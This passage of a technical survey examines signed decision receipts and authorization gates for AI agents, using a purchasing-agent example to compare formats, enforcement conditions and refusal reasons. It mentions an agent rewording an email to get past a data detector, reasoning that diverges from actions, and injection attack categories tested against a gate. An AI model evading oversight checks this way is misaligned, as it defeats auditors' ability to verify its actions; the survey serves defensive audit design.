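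Farley lists eleven implementations of ACTA. Eight are software from ScopeBlind or Veritas Acta, the project behind the format. Of the other three, Microsoft's toolkit only reads receipts, Amazon's evaluates policies but doesn't produce receipts, and Sigstore's public log supplies independent timestamps. A reviewer who built a separate verifier found that the previous version of the draft contradicted itself about which data the signature covers, and Farley has since corrected it. The format is therefore usable, but nearly all the software that writes receipts in it comes from one source.

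The second draft addresses logs that, as in the email case, record only completed actions. Bradley B (2026), in *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization*, therefore requires a signed record of every decision, with the same protection for denials as for permissions. Four disclosures must accompany it:

- what the signature covers, since signing at the time of the decision attests to the decision, while signing when someone retrieves the record attests only to what the log now contains;
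- what establishes that the decision came before its effect, and whether that evidence comes from the party that wrote the record;
- whether the writer also enforces the decision, because a denial from a gate that only gives advice doesn't show that the action was stopped;
- how any deadline was calculated, stated as a rule that existed before the run.

Under the draft, a system should also create a record whenever a decision enters a state that someone may need to reason about. If order 4 had waited an hour for the manager, a system that recorded only final outcomes would have had no entry during that hour, and nobody could have told whether the request was pending or lost. Bradley B, of 11 AI Blockchain Developments, draws on experience with a live authorization system. However, the draft defines no message format and lists no implementations, so it is closer to a set of requirements for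 receipts than to a receipt.

Both drafts treat a decision as a different event from its execution. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, builds a whole protocol on that separation, with four kinds of signed record, which Abak calls artifacts. For order 4 they would contain the following:

- Decision: the gate releases the order, with the policy basis for doing so and a hash of the input.
- Control: the gate reports that it sent the instruction, or the purchasing system reports that it received it, with a hash of the authorised action.
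- Execution: the purchasing system reports that it executed the order, failed to, or suppressed it, with a hash of the action it attempted.
- Effect: someone reports the resulting state, such as a confirmed order on the supplier's site, and declares whether they are independent of the purchasing system.

One artifact cannot substitute for another. If the purchasing system never reports back, AIREP's checking tool marks the execution as missing and the set as incomplete, without concluding that the order failed. Order 2 might have only a Decision artifact with the verb "block", and the lack of an Execution artifact would not prove that nobody placed the order. AIREP is weaker on policy versions because a Decision artifact has to state a policy basis but not the exact version, so an auditor may be unable to reapply the original rules.

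Abak, an independent researcher, released a beta version of the protocol in September 2026 and calls it experimental. One outside developer has written software that produces artifacts under version 0.1.2. Another has written a verifier for version 0.2. Its output matched the project's expected results in 17 of 18 cases, and the project attributes the mismatch to an error in those expected results. Since the two programs use different versions, nobody has yet shown that independently written software can produce and check the same artifacts.

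Unlike the earlier designs, the last one is mainly meant to help the agent repair a refused proposal. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, University of Surrey, 2026) considers agents that manage mobile networks, for example by putting a radio cell to sleep when traffic is low. Software between the agent and the network checks each proposal and returns a "typed Reject Receipt" for every one it refuses. The receipt gives a reason code from a fixed list that includes outdated information, a conflict with another request and a veto by a verifier. It also contains the violated conditions, a hash of the state that the software evaluated, and guidance on whether and how to retry. Some fields would be useful to auditors too. Each receipt has an attempt number and a reference to the original request, so in the email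 case from *Auditable Agents* an auditor would at least see that the second email followed a blocked first one. The researchers tested their design offline and in a radio emulator, and they assumed that no component acts maliciously.

| | ACTA | Decision-records draft | AIREP (Decision) | Reject Receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Permissions, denials, holds | Every decision | Permissions, blocks, holds | Rejections only |
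| Action | Tool name, no raw arguments | Left open | Hash of the input | Fingerprint of the action |
| Policy version | Optional hash | Left open | Basis required, version optional | In a separate audit record |
| Reason | Optional code | Left open | Policy basis | Code and violated conditions |
| State read | Optional evidence entries | Left open | References to evidence | Hash of the state |
| Status of each instruction | No field | No field | No field | Violated conditions only |

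The last row shows the largest difference from the sample receipts. Any of these formats can record that a gate denied order 2, but none has a standard field for recording that C was in force on Monday and revoked by Tuesday. ACTA and AIREP allow extensions that could hold this information, but a system that needs to explain changing constraints would have to define one.

### How much detail to keep

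The designs differ most in content. Aegis, the gate that Nian and colleagues tested, records the full arguments and output of every tool call, while Farley forbids raw prompts and tool arguments in receipts. In the email case, the auditor needs to know whether the second email still contained the customer's details. The full text would show this, but hashes of the two emails would show only that the text had changed. However, a log with the full text is also another copy of the customer's data, and the people who read audit logs may have no other reason to see it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with the data minimisation principle in laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and they don't claim to have resolved the conflict.

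Farley's draft isn't fully consistent about its ban on raw arguments, because it allows an optional field with a hash of large data, such as a tool's input, and a preview of the first 256 characters. For a short email, that preview could include the customer's name and most of the message. An implementer who follows the ban strictly can't use the preview for tool inputs.

Abak warns that a hash may not hide predictable content, because anyone can hash guesses and compare the results. There are only a million possible amounts between €0.01 and €10,000.00, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them in seconds, so a hash of "€620.00" alone doesn't keep the amount secret. The usual remedy is a salt, a random value that the software adds before hashing and keeps private. ACTA has an optional mode that gives each field its own salt and combines the resulting hashes, pair by pair, into a single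 value inside the signed receipt. To reveal the amount of order 4 without revealing the supplier's name, the operator gives the auditor the amount, its salt and the few intermediate hashes needed to recompute the combined value. If nobody keeps the original values and salts, the signature remains valid but the auditor can no longer check A.

The gate could also record a finding about the text instead of the text itself. In the email case, the receipt might state "contains customer data: yes" for the first email and "no" for the second. This discloses very little and, in principle, lets an auditor check the rule. But the auditor has to trust the gate's detector, which is unwise if they suspect the agent reworded the email to get past it.

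Many models write out their reasoning before they act. In the email case, this text might include a plan to evade the check, which would be a valuable lead. But Hu and colleagues cite studies in which models' stated rationales diverged from their actions, so an innocent-sounding rationale is weak evidence that the agent removed the customer's details. If an organisation keeps reasoning text, it should store it apart from the receipt's fields and label it as the model's statement, so that nobody mistakes it for the gate's reason.

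One compromise is to record more detail for some decisions than for others. In the wireless design, Liu and colleagues keep a minimal record of every final decision. For approvals that needed extra evidence, they keep a fuller record that includes the versions of the tools, models and policies involved. They accept that routine approvals can then be audited only in less detail. Abak recommends another compromise, which is to keep sensitive content in a separate, encrypted store with its own access rules and deletion dates, and to put only a reference in the receipt. An auditor investigating a complaint can then request the text of one email without gaining access to all of them.

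Proposition 1 sets a lower limit on any such compromise. To check A, B and C, an auditor needs the supplier, the amount, the approval and the history of each instruction. A purchasing receipt can omit the delivery address and the model's reasoning, since none of the three requires them. A rule about customer data in emails is harder to audit, because the email text must be stored somewhere for as long as anyone may need to check the rule independently of the gate.

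## Making the receipt match the decision that was enforced

The receipt for order 2 shows that gate G1 denied €620 of desk chairs on Monday at 14:00, and it has the fields an auditor needs to check that decision. But the gate writes the receipt while the executor places the order, so the chairs could still arrive on Wednesday. The receipt is good evidence of what happened only if it matches both the signal the executor received and what the executor then did.

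### Four conditions for agreement

Let *x* be the action that the gate checked and *r* its receipt. Let *I* be the inputs the gate actually read, *V* the policy version it applied, and *s* the control signal that reached the executor. If the executor did something as a result, call that action *y*. With *H* for a hash function, the receipt agrees with the enforced decision when:

```
1.  decision(r) = s
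2.  inputs(r) = H(I)  and  policy(r) = V
3.  if y took effect, then s = allow, and s came first
4.  if y took effect, then H(y) = H(x)
```

Each condition can fail while the other three hold:

- Condition 1: The gate denies order 2 and writes a correct receipt. The code that passes the result to the executor expects one reason code, gets three, and falls back on "allow". The executor orders the chairs.
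- Condition 2: On Tuesday at 15:00 the gate still has version 7 in memory, in which C forbids all purchases, so it denies order 4. The logging code looks up the current version number. The receipt therefore shows a denial under version 8, which contains nothing that forbids the order.
- Condition 3: Order 4 arrives before the manager has approved it. The gate sends a hold and records a hold. The executor treats the hold as a slow reply, waits five minutes and places the order.
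- Condition 4: The gate allows order 4 at €620. The purchasing software then adds express delivery and orders for €665, which the manager never approved.

An auditor with only the receipts and the policy files could detect only the wrong version number, by applying version 8 to the recorded inputs and getting a different answer. The auditor couldn't detect the other faults because they involve the signal or the executed action, and the receipt doesn't contain either.

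Condition 4 also depends on what the hash covers. Two programs can write the same action with its fields in a different order, so a system puts each action into a standard, or canonical, form before hashing it. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control layer for agents that reduces three versions of one email request to the same form and hash. One version has its fields in a different order, and another has a space after the message text and an empty extra field. Ignoring that space is harmless in an email but could matter in a password or a file. Equal hashes therefore show only that two actions match in what the canonical form preserves.

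### One evaluation for the signal and the receipt

Condition 1 holds automatically if the signal and the receipt come from the same result and nothing alters either of them afterwards. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, builds an architecture called Agentic Redux on this idea. Agents propose changes to a shared state, and a central component, the meta-agent, checks each proposal against rules that must always hold. Despite its name, the meta-agent works through a fixed checklist and doesn't need a language model. In one of Sterling's examples, two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. The budget covers either purchase but not both. The meta-agent would handle them like this:

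1. It takes one proposal, say the $45,000, and computes what the state would be afterwards.
2. It checks that state against each rule in turn.
3. Every rule holds, so in a single step it adopts the new state and adds a log entry marked "approved".
4. It takes the $60,000 proposal, computes a total of $105,000 and stops at the budget rule. It adds an entry marked "rejected", with the name of the rule and a message, and leaves the state as it was.

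A rule can also call for human review. The entry is then marked "escalated", and the proposal joins a queue.

Sterling's Audit Log Integrity theorem states that each such decision adds exactly one entry to the log, that no other step adds one, and that entries never change. If the state changes, the log contains an approved entry for the action that changed it. If the meta-agent declines a proposal, the log contains the decision and the reason.

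The proof applies to a mathematical model of the system, written in a typed lambda calculus, a formal notation for programs. In the model, the log and the business data are parts of one state, so a single step updates both and a crash can't happen between the two updates. The model also handles one proposal at a time. Each rule must depend only on the state, and the function that applies an action must always return a result. The theorem doesn't assume that the proposals are good, so they can come from a confused or malicious agent.

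The theorem doesn't guarantee that the rules express the real policy or that the harness records facts from the outside world correctly. Sterling also points out that real software has bugs and recommends a separate monitoring layer around each agent. The theorem applies only to the software's own state. If that state has a field for "order placed", the theorem guarantees a log entry for any change to the field, but not that the supplier received the order. The theorem therefore covers condition 1 inside the model and can't establish conditions 3 and 4 for anything outside it.

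It also helps little with condition 2. Sterling's introduction describes approval entries that contain the new state and a proof that every rule holds. The formal definition of an entry contains only an identifier, the time, the outcome, the action and, for a proposal that the meta-agent declined, the failed rule and a message. An auditor with the initial state and the exact code could recompute later states by reapplying the approved actions in order, but the entry doesn't identify that code. The paper's proofs also need an independent check, because a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix that contains them. Sterling found errors in earlier versions of some proofs and considers the current ones correct.

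In ordinary software, sending a signal and storing a record are two operations, and a fault can stop one without stopping the other. Even when both succeed and the record matches the signal, the signal itself can be wrong. If the evaluation misapplies A, for example, the executor gets the wrong signal and the receipt records that same signal.

### The receipt as the permission

Orders from a purchasing agent go to a supplier outside the system, so no single step can update both the log and the world. But the executor can refuse to act without a valid receipt, which makes the receipt the permission. Fatmi designed Faramesh this way. For order 4, the steps would be:

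1. The gate puts the order into canonical form and hashes it.
2. It evaluates the order under the current policy version and a hash of the relevant state.
3. It adds a record to its log with the order's hash, the policy version, the state hash and the decision.
4. If the decision is to allow, it signs a permit that contains the same values and expires after a time.
5. The executor checks the signature, the expiry and whether the permit matches the order it is about to place. If any check fails, it does nothing.

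The executor therefore enforces conditions 3 and 4 itself. To test this, Fatmi tried to get around the gate by calling a tool directly, reaching it through a different software library, and reusing an old permit for a new action. Fatmi made 10,000 attempts of each kind and another 50,000 under an outdated policy version. None succeeded. The tests ran on one workstation with an executor built for the purpose.

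Fatmi's coverage figure for Faramesh is harder to interpret. Coverage is one minus the share of execution attempts that ran without a valid permit, and Faramesh scored 0.9993 in normal operation. Taken literally, about 7 attempts in 10,000 ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests, but an executor that rejects everything without a valid permit should score exactly 1. Either some actions ran without one, or the measure also counts attempts that the executor rejected.

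*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a conceptual book without measurements, lists the assumptions behind this kind of guarantee. Every path to an action must pass through a correct enforcement point, the signing keys must be intact, and the executed action must be identical to the verified one. The last assumption is condition 4, so the guarantee holds only if the executor compares the action it is about to run with the one that was verified.

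A permit must also be the right kind for the action. Tang and colleagues describe a trading system that reserves funds for an order and later treats the reservation as permission to send the order, although nobody has checked the live price or the risk limit. In their own design, each kind of receipt has its own type, and the component that sends trades rejects reservations.

Organisations keep receipts for years and send copies to auditors, so if receipts served as permissions, each copy would be a licence to spend €620. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the record from the permission. In its design, EBL-Core, a decision record doesn't authorise anything by itself. Once a verifier has checked a record that allows an action, the system may issue a separate grant for that action, which can be used only once. In 100 trials, 32 processes tried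 to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded each time. The grants were held in one program's memory, so the trials don't cover grants stored across several machines.

Faramesh uses an action's hash to prevent repeats. When 64 parallel workers sent a million copies of one request, the action never ran twice. But if the company legitimately orders the same chairs from the same supplier next month, that order will have the same hash unless it contains something unique, such as an order number.

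### Recomputing the decision

A permit shows that the gate allowed an order, and the gate may have been wrong to do so. To check, somebody can write a second program that repeats the evaluation:

1. It fetches the recorded inputs and the recorded policy version, and confirms that their hashes match the receipt.
2. It evaluates the action with its own code.
3. It compares its decision with the recorded one and reports any difference.

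This works only if the same inputs always give the same decision. In EBL-Core, the evaluation may therefore use only the inputs it is given, including the time. For example, Instruction B expired on Friday at 17:00, so a checker that used its own clock a week later would reach a different decision on Monday's order.

Wu and colleagues supply a separately written verifier with their software. All 34 of their fixed test cases, and 15 further checks on grants and altered data, gave the specified result. Zhu and Wang also wrote a separate checker for their gate. In 32 test cases, they sent 258 tool calls through two publicly available agent systems, and every decision and chain of receipts matched. In both projects, the same team was responsible for the gate and the checker, so both could contain the same misreading of a policy.

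Recomputation also cannot detect wrong inputs or a wrong signal. Suppose a fault makes the gate read "approvals: none" when the manager has approved order 4. The gate denies the order, and the checker confirms that a denial is correct for those inputs. Only a look at the approval system would reveal the mistake. The checker does not examine the signal either, so if the error handler sent "allow" for order 2, the receipt still contains a correct denial and passes every test.

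Some gates aren't fully repeatable. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes one that applies 170 policy rules and sends ambiguous cases to a language model, whose output may differ on a repeat run. A receipt from such a gate has to include the model's output as an input. The checker can then confirm that the gate acted on that output, but not that the output was sensible.

### Why a denial needs no receipt

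Requiring a permit makes a record necessary for every action that goes through the executor. In logical form, the executor enforces the first of these lines, and the second is the same statement turned round:

```
effect     ⇒  valid permit
no permit  ⇒  no effect
```

Neither line makes a receipt necessary for a denial. A denial just requires that nothing happens, and nothing happens by default. The same fault can therefore have different consequences for the order that the gate allows and the one that it denies:

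| Fault | Order 4 (allow) | Order 2 (deny) |
|---|---|---|
| The gate crashes before it writes anything | The order stops, and the user complains | The order stops, as it should, and the log has no denial |
| The harness loses the call before it reaches the gate | The order stops, and the user complains | The order stops, and no rule was ever evaluated |
| The receipt has the wrong policy version | The executor rejects it | Nothing in the run depends on the error |
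| Someone adds a forged receipt to the log | The executor rejects a permit without a valid signature | The log shows a denial that no evaluation produced |

Faults that affect allowed actions tend to be noticed because they stop legitimate work. When an action is denied, the system behaves correctly even if the record is missing or false, so nobody has a reason to look for the problem.

The safety mechanism itself can also cause denials. In 200 of Fatmi's trials, the gate timed out or an operator's kill switch was on, and the gate correctly denied or deferred the action each time. No policy rule had failed in those trials, so a receipt that gave `supplier_not_listed` as the reason would be false, even though the executor would behave the same.

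Recomputation can expose a false denial if the recorded inputs don't justify it, but it can't check a missing receipt. When the same evaluation emits both the signal and the receipt, each denial comes with a record, provided the evaluation finishes. A designer could also have the harness pass a refusal back to the model only with a signed receipt attached, so that a missing receipt would stall the run and someone would notice. The gate would still have no record of calls that never reach it.

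### Writing before acting

Even for an allowed action, a valid permit doesn't prove that the decision was logged. In Faramesh, the executor checks the permit but not the log. If the gate issued a permit and crashed before storing the record, the executor would still place order 4, and the log would contain no record of the decision. The gate therefore has to store the record safely before it releases the permit.

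The timing of the record also matters if the system crashes. If the system places an order before recording it, a crash between the two steps leaves an unrecorded order. Recording first is better, even though a crash can then leave a record of an order that may not exist, because the auditor at least knows which order to ask the supplier about.

A record written before the action can't also prove the result, so many designs write a second record afterwards. AIREP has separate artifacts for the decision and the execution, and *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) divides the process into five checkpoints. The system first checks whether the action is admissible and opens a record for it. It notes the agent's assumptions and waits for a person's approval if the policy requires it. After the action, it adds the outcome and closes the record. If the purchasing system crashes after placing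 order 4, the record stays open. Someone has to find out what happened before trying again, since a blind retry could buy the chairs twice.

The write itself can fail, for example because the disk is full. Under Fatmi's rule, an action may run only if the gate explicitly permits it, and missing policies, unavailable information and system faults lead to a denial or a deferral. By this rule, if the gate can't store the receipt for order 4, it doesn't release the permit. The 200 trials mentioned above used timeouts and a kill switch, so they don't show what Faramesh does when a write fails.

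Under this policy, known as failing closed, a gate that denies an action because it can't write to the log can't log the denial either. The system needs a second place to record these denials, or the log will have a gap where the gate refused everything. Failing closed also lets anyone who can fill the disk stop the agent from working.

The alternative is to let some actions through unchecked. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a system that limits how much of a resource agents can use. (It is unrelated to the gate of the same name that Nian and colleagues tested.) The system compares each request with a stored description of the tool and, if it has none, treats the request as outside the scope of its policy. An auditor who found no denials for such a tool couldn't conclude that its use complied with the limits. Developers can test for this kind of behaviour in advance. The AgentTrust project, for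 instance, has 13 automated tests of whether its gate remains safe when individual components break.

### Changes between the check and the action

All four conditions can hold for an order that should no longer go ahead. Suppose the gate allows order 4 at 15:00, the order waits in a queue, and at 15:02 the user forbids all purchases again. At 15:04 the executor places exactly the order that the gate allowed. The receipt is accurate, but the permission it records ended two minutes before the purchase.

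Security engineers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. Zhu and Wang check every action again at the moment it takes effect, in an operation that nothing can interrupt. If the policy or the relevant state has changed by then, the outcome is Reauthorize. EBL-Core makes a similar check when the executor uses the grant, and a change to the action, policy, evidence or context leads to a denial or a new decision. Repeating the check shortly before the action would shorten the gap but not close it.

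A system can close the gap completely when it controls both the instructions and the effect, as with a change to its own database. The purchasing agent's system could block changes to the instructions while it places an order, but it doesn't control the supplier's website, so the supplier could still change the price in that time. A conditional order, which the supplier accepts only at €620, would prevent a purchase at the new price.

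Designers also have to decide which changes should invalidate a permit. Faramesh puts a hash of the state into each permit and rejects the permit if the hash no longer matches. If the hash covers all of the company's purchasing data, a colleague's order for paper clips will invalidate the permit for the chairs, but if it covers only the supplier list, the permit will stay valid after an approval is withdrawn. For order 4, the hash should cover the approval, the supplier's place on the list and the status of A, B and C.

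Sterling avoids the gap by allowing only one activity at a time. When the meta-agent escalates a proposal to a person, everything else stops until that person decides, so the decision always fits the current state. This suits Sterling's case of a doctor who has to respond to a patient's relapse, but a purchasing department probably wouldn't accept a halt to all orders while one manager decides.

Caching can make the gap much longer. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a gate that stores its verdicts and returns them in under 5 milliseconds when the same tool call comes up again. The purchasing agent's first order of the week, for €200 from a listed supplier, was denied on Monday only because of C. If the agent repeated the order on Tuesday at 11:00, an hour after the user had lifted C, a stored verdict would still deny it. Such a cache has to drop the affected verdicts whenever an instruction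 changes, and a receipt based on a stored verdict should give the time of the original evaluation.

### When the gate only advises

Some gates can't stop an action. They only evaluate it and return advice, or they are notified after it has happened. A company might run a new policy this way for a month to see what it would block. The receipt for order 2 could then contain the right inputs, the right policy version and the decision "deny" even though the chairs are on their way. The gate sent no control signal, so there is nothing to compare the decision with under condition 1.

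ElephantBroker has both an advisory path and an enforcing one, and in the enforcing path a blocked tool never runs. A reader of the receipts needs to know which path produced them. Bradley B's draft requires such a disclosure, and Wang gives each action a value that describes how far the system could enforce an approval:

- `pre_execution_gate`: the system, or a component attached to it, could pause the action before it had any effect.
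- `delegated_runtime_control`: another component enforced the decision, and this system kept the record.
- `runtime_controlled`: the action ran to completion with no firm stop for review beforehand.
- `observe_only`: the evidence arrived after the action, or after the agent had given up.

Only the first two values describe an enforced refusal. Under the other two, "deny" means the gate classified the action as a policy violation, but the action may still have happened.

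### The Aegis measurements

There is still little evidence on how such gates perform. Some of the more detailed results are for Aegis, the gate that Nian and colleagues use to show that signed records are practical. Its developers, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), report them in *AEGIS*. The gate has four components. A library inside the agent's program intercepts each tool call and pauses the agent. A separate gateway then extracts all the text from the call's arguments, searches it for 22 patterns of known attacks, applies the policy and returns allow, block or pending. The other two components are a signed log and a dashboard where a person decides on pending calls.

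The developers put together 48 attacks, and Aegis blocked all of them before they took effect. Eleven tried to smuggle commands into database queries, 11 tried to smuggle instructions into the model's input, and 8 tried to insert shell commands. The rest tried to reach forbidden folders or sensitive files, send data out, or hide harmful text in deeply nested arguments. On 500 harmless calls, Aegis raised 6 false alarms, a rate of 1.2%. All 6 were legitimate database queries with an "or" in their conditions, which resembles a common attack. An agent that often writes such queries would trigger false alarms more often.

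The developers chose the 48 attacks from known techniques, so the perfect score doesn't predict how Aegis would handle new ones, as they acknowledge. Even if the attacks had been a random sample, a perfect score on 48 would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. *AgentTrust* reports a larger test, also written by its developers, in which its gate gave the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios.

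Over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local machine, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A chart in the same paper gives slightly different values, including a median of 8.1 milliseconds. The developers say they timed text extraction, the round trip to the gateway, call classification and policy evaluation. They don't mention signing or storing the record, so the 8.3 milliseconds may not include the time spent on the receipt.

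Recording the decision probably adds little delay. Fatmi timed recording separately and found a median of 0.71 milliseconds, about a third of Faramesh's total. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gate inside an operating system, reports 0.73 microseconds for its hash-chained record of each decision, about a thousand times less. The two figures may measure different operations, since computing a hash in memory is much faster than waiting for a disk to confirm that it has stored an entry. Only waiting for the disk protects the record from a crash. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports an overhead of under a millisecond, but that figure covers only policy evaluation and comes from the company's internal tests.

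None of the reported Aegis tests checks whether the receipts agree with what happened. The gateway makes the decision, but the library in the agent's program has to carry it out, and the developers assume that both parts work correctly. They also exclude calls that bypass the library, so condition 3 is an assumption for those calls. To test the agreement conditions, someone would have to record the signal as it reaches the library and the call as it reaches the tool, then compare both with the signed receipts, including in runs where a component fails. Nian and colleagues say they haven't yet fully audited a deployed system, and they would like other groups to replicate their results.

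## When the stated reason for a refusal is correct

A receipt can match the enforced decision and still give the wrong reason for it. For order 2, gate G1 sent a denial, the executor placed nothing, and the receipt shows a denial with three reason codes. The user who wanted the chairs will ask what to change, and an auditor will ask whether the policy really forbade the order. Both will rely on the codes, which can be right or wrong in five respects:

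- Soundness: each code names a condition that the gate evaluated and that failed.
- Completeness: every condition that failed has a code.
- No surplus: the agent has to deal with every item on the list. An item is surplus if the order would go through once the agent had dealt with all the others.
- Effect on the outcome: if the named obstacle alone disappeared, the gate would allow the order.
- True facts: the information that the check read was correct.

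These properties are largely independent, as some possible receipts from the purchasing agent's week show. The `order_not_ready` in the fourth row comes from an invented check that fails whenever any other check fails.

| Order and reported codes | Sound | Complete | No surplus | Removing one obstacle changes the outcome | Facts true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1: `purchases_forbidden` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
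| Order 2: `approval_missing` only | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Order 2: all three codes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Order 2: all three and `order_not_ready` | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Order 4, after the approval system wrongly returns "none": `approval_missing` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every code in the table is sound, but only the receipt for order 1 has all five properties. A receipt that gave `supplier_not_listed` for order 1 would be unsound, because the supplier for that order was on the list.

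### A formal account of sound refusals

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) defines soundness mathematically. In its example, an app helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The app checks her draft and records that it is ready, and then she edits it. The record is still there, but it concerns the old draft.

Before the app acts, a gate runs five checks:

- Validity: the records have a defined meaning, and the sources support what the current message asserts.
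- Required claims: a reliable message supports every claim that the action depends on.
- Witnesses: the evidence for the action is present, and no later event has made it stale.
- Authority: the necessary permission or consent is on record.
- Actuation: the policy permits the requested change, and the change leads to the expected result.

An action is acceptable only if it passes all five. For each check, Alglave and Cousot list the exact conditions that count as failure. The witness check, for instance, fails if the action cites a record that nobody can find, if evidence is missing or if evidence is stale. They prove that the lists cover every case:

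```
the action is not acceptable  ⇔  at least one check fails
a check fails                 ⇔  at least one listed reason holds for it
```

A gate is reject-sound if, whenever it rejects an action and reports a check and a reason, that reason holds for that check. A reject-sound gate therefore never rejects an acceptable action. If it also never accepts an unacceptable one and always returns an answer, all its decisions are correct by the standard of the five checks.

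This definition is slightly weaker than the one for receipts, because it doesn't require the gate to have evaluated the check it reports. A gate that guessed `approval_missing` without checking would still be reject-sound if its guesses were always correct. An auditor needs more, because the receipt should give the basis for the decision as well as a true statement about the order.

Reject-soundness also requires only one true reason. After Oma's edit, the app tries to mark the new draft as ready, and every check fails except actuation. Seven reasons for refusing are sound: the old form check is stale; the new draft has no picture check, no form check and no confirmation as evidence; Oma has not authorized marking it as ready; nothing supports the claim that it is ready; and the message makes that claim anyway. The gate reports only the stale form check. If Oma repeated that check and tried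 again, the gate would refuse again, because the new draft also needs a picture check and her confirmation. But a list of all seven reasons would be partly redundant. For example, her confirmation is missing both as evidence and as authority, but she only has to confirm once.

### When a gate can work out the reason

Sometimes a gate can tell that it must refuse but not why. Suppose that the purchasing gate asks a finance service about each order, and the service answers only "clear" or "not clear". Two situations produce "not clear":

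| Situation | Correct decision | Sound reason |
|---|---|---|
| No approval, listed supplier | Deny | `approval_missing` |
| Approval, unlisted supplier | Deny | `supplier_not_listed` |

The gate should deny the order in both cases, but it can't soundly report either code, because each is false in one of the two situations. Alglave and Cousot prove more generally that a gate can attach a sound reason to every refusal only if, for each observation it rejects, at least one reason holds in all the situations that could have produced that observation.

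If the service also returned "not clear" whenever it was overloaded, some of the orders that got that result would be acceptable. The gate should still withhold permission, but it couldn't accurately report that a check had failed. It should instead record that it could not determine the order's status.

When a program can list all the possible situations and decide every check, it can also find the reasons. It groups the situations that the gate can't tell apart. For each group that the gate must reject, it picks one situation, lists the reasons that hold there, and looks for one that also holds in the rest of the group. If there is none, the designers can add a broader code, such as "approval missing or supplier not listed", or give the gate more information. In the passport example, Oma might edit her draft before the readiness check without anything recording the edit. The readiness service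 returns the same answer either way, so analyzing that answer further can't help. Adding a second service that detects edits lets the gate make the right decision and give a sound reason.

Choosing which information to add can be difficult. Finding the smallest set of services that lets the gate decide correctly is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on all large cases. A set that is enough for the correct decision may still not be enough for the correct reason, as with the finance service.

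### Three failures at once

On Monday at 14:00, order 2 fails A, B and C. Suppose that the gate checks them in that order and stops at the first failure:

1. It reports `approval_missing`, and the agent gets the manager's approval.
2. It reports `supplier_not_listed`, and the agent switches to a listed supplier.
3. It reports `purchases_forbidden`, and the agent waits until the user lifts the ban on Tuesday.

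Each report is sound, but the agent needs three refusals to learn what it could have learned from a complete list after one. It may need more if the manager's approval covers only the order the manager saw, because the change of supplier in step 2 would then invalidate the approval and the gate would report `approval_missing` a second time. An agent with the complete list could choose the supplier before asking for approval.

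Even a complete list doesn't settle which constraint caused the refusal. A common test for a cause is to remove it and see whether the result changes. The rule for these orders is:

`deny = (A fails) or (B fails) or (C fails)`

The gate would still deny order 2 if any one of A, B and C were removed, because the other two would still fail. Testing the constraints by removing one at a time therefore wrongly suggests that none of them caused the refusal. Philosophers call such a refusal overdetermined. A more useful test keeps one failure and repairs the other two. If order 2 had a listed supplier and no ban, the gate would still deny it for lack of approval. The unlisted supplier alone or the ban alone would also be enough, so no single failure is necessary. The gate allows an order only when A, B and C all pass.

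Alglave and Cousot had the same difficulty with a test of their own software. They used three valid and five invalid cases, and the full set of checks gave the right result on all eight. They then removed the five acceptance checks one at a time, and each time the remaining checks still rejected all the invalid cases. They say that the test can't establish what any one of the five contributes. In a separate test, the gate refused to export a passport form that had changed after Oma confirmed it. Two conditions failed at once, so Alglave and Cousot don't attribute the refusal to stale evidence alone. To measure the effect of one check, a tester needs a case that fails only that check. The same problem affects experiments that delete an instruction from a model's context to see whether that instruction caused a refusal.

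### How the order of checks selects the reason

When a gate reports only one of several failures, the order of its checks determines which one. *Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) specifies that order for the Continuity Kernel, a component that controls changes to an agent's long-term state, such as its memories and policies. Each proposed change goes through 17 checks in a fixed sequence, and the kernel stops at the first failure. Its receipt marks the earlier checks as passed, gives the reason for the failed one, and marks the later ones as not evaluated.

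Suppose a proposed change is waiting for these checks when another change replaces the version it builds on and an administrator withdraws the proposer's permission. The version check runs before the permission check, so the receipt lists an outdated version as the reason for refusal. The proposer may redo the work on the new version and only then discover that they no longer have permission. An analyst who counts reason codes in the log will also undercount unauthorised attempts, because some are recorded under an earlier failure. Readers can recognise both risks from the "not evaluated" marks.

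Checking constraints in the wrong order can make an agent wait pointlessly. If the approval system is down and the supplier is unlisted, a gate that checks approval first might have the agent retry later, even though the purchase can't succeed with that supplier. Under its rules, the kernel reports any permanent failure it can already establish before it reports missing evidence.

The kernel signs its receipts, but a signature doesn't make the stated reason correct. He and Yu distinguish a receipt in which a trusted key attests to the reported stage and reason from one whose decision somebody can reproduce from the stored inputs and versions. Only reproducing the decision tests whether the kernel evaluated the change correctly, and it covers the checks after the first failure only if whoever runs it continues through them.

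He and Yu (2026) also consider overlapping reasons in *Cognitive Admission Control*, which describes a gate for risky changes to computer infrastructure, such as making a backup database the main one. The policy lists the evidence an agent must provide, and one piece of evidence can have several defects, such as being too old and coming from an untrusted source. When the gate has no usable evidence, a fixed order of precedence determines which defect it reports, and this choice doesn't affect the decision.

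Ranking the defects in a fixed order makes the reason for a refusal reproducible. Someone who recomputes the decision can also compare the reasons and treat any difference as a fault. But the order is a convention, so the reported defect isn't necessarily more important than the others. If the designers reversed the order, the same evidence would lead to the same decision with a different reason.

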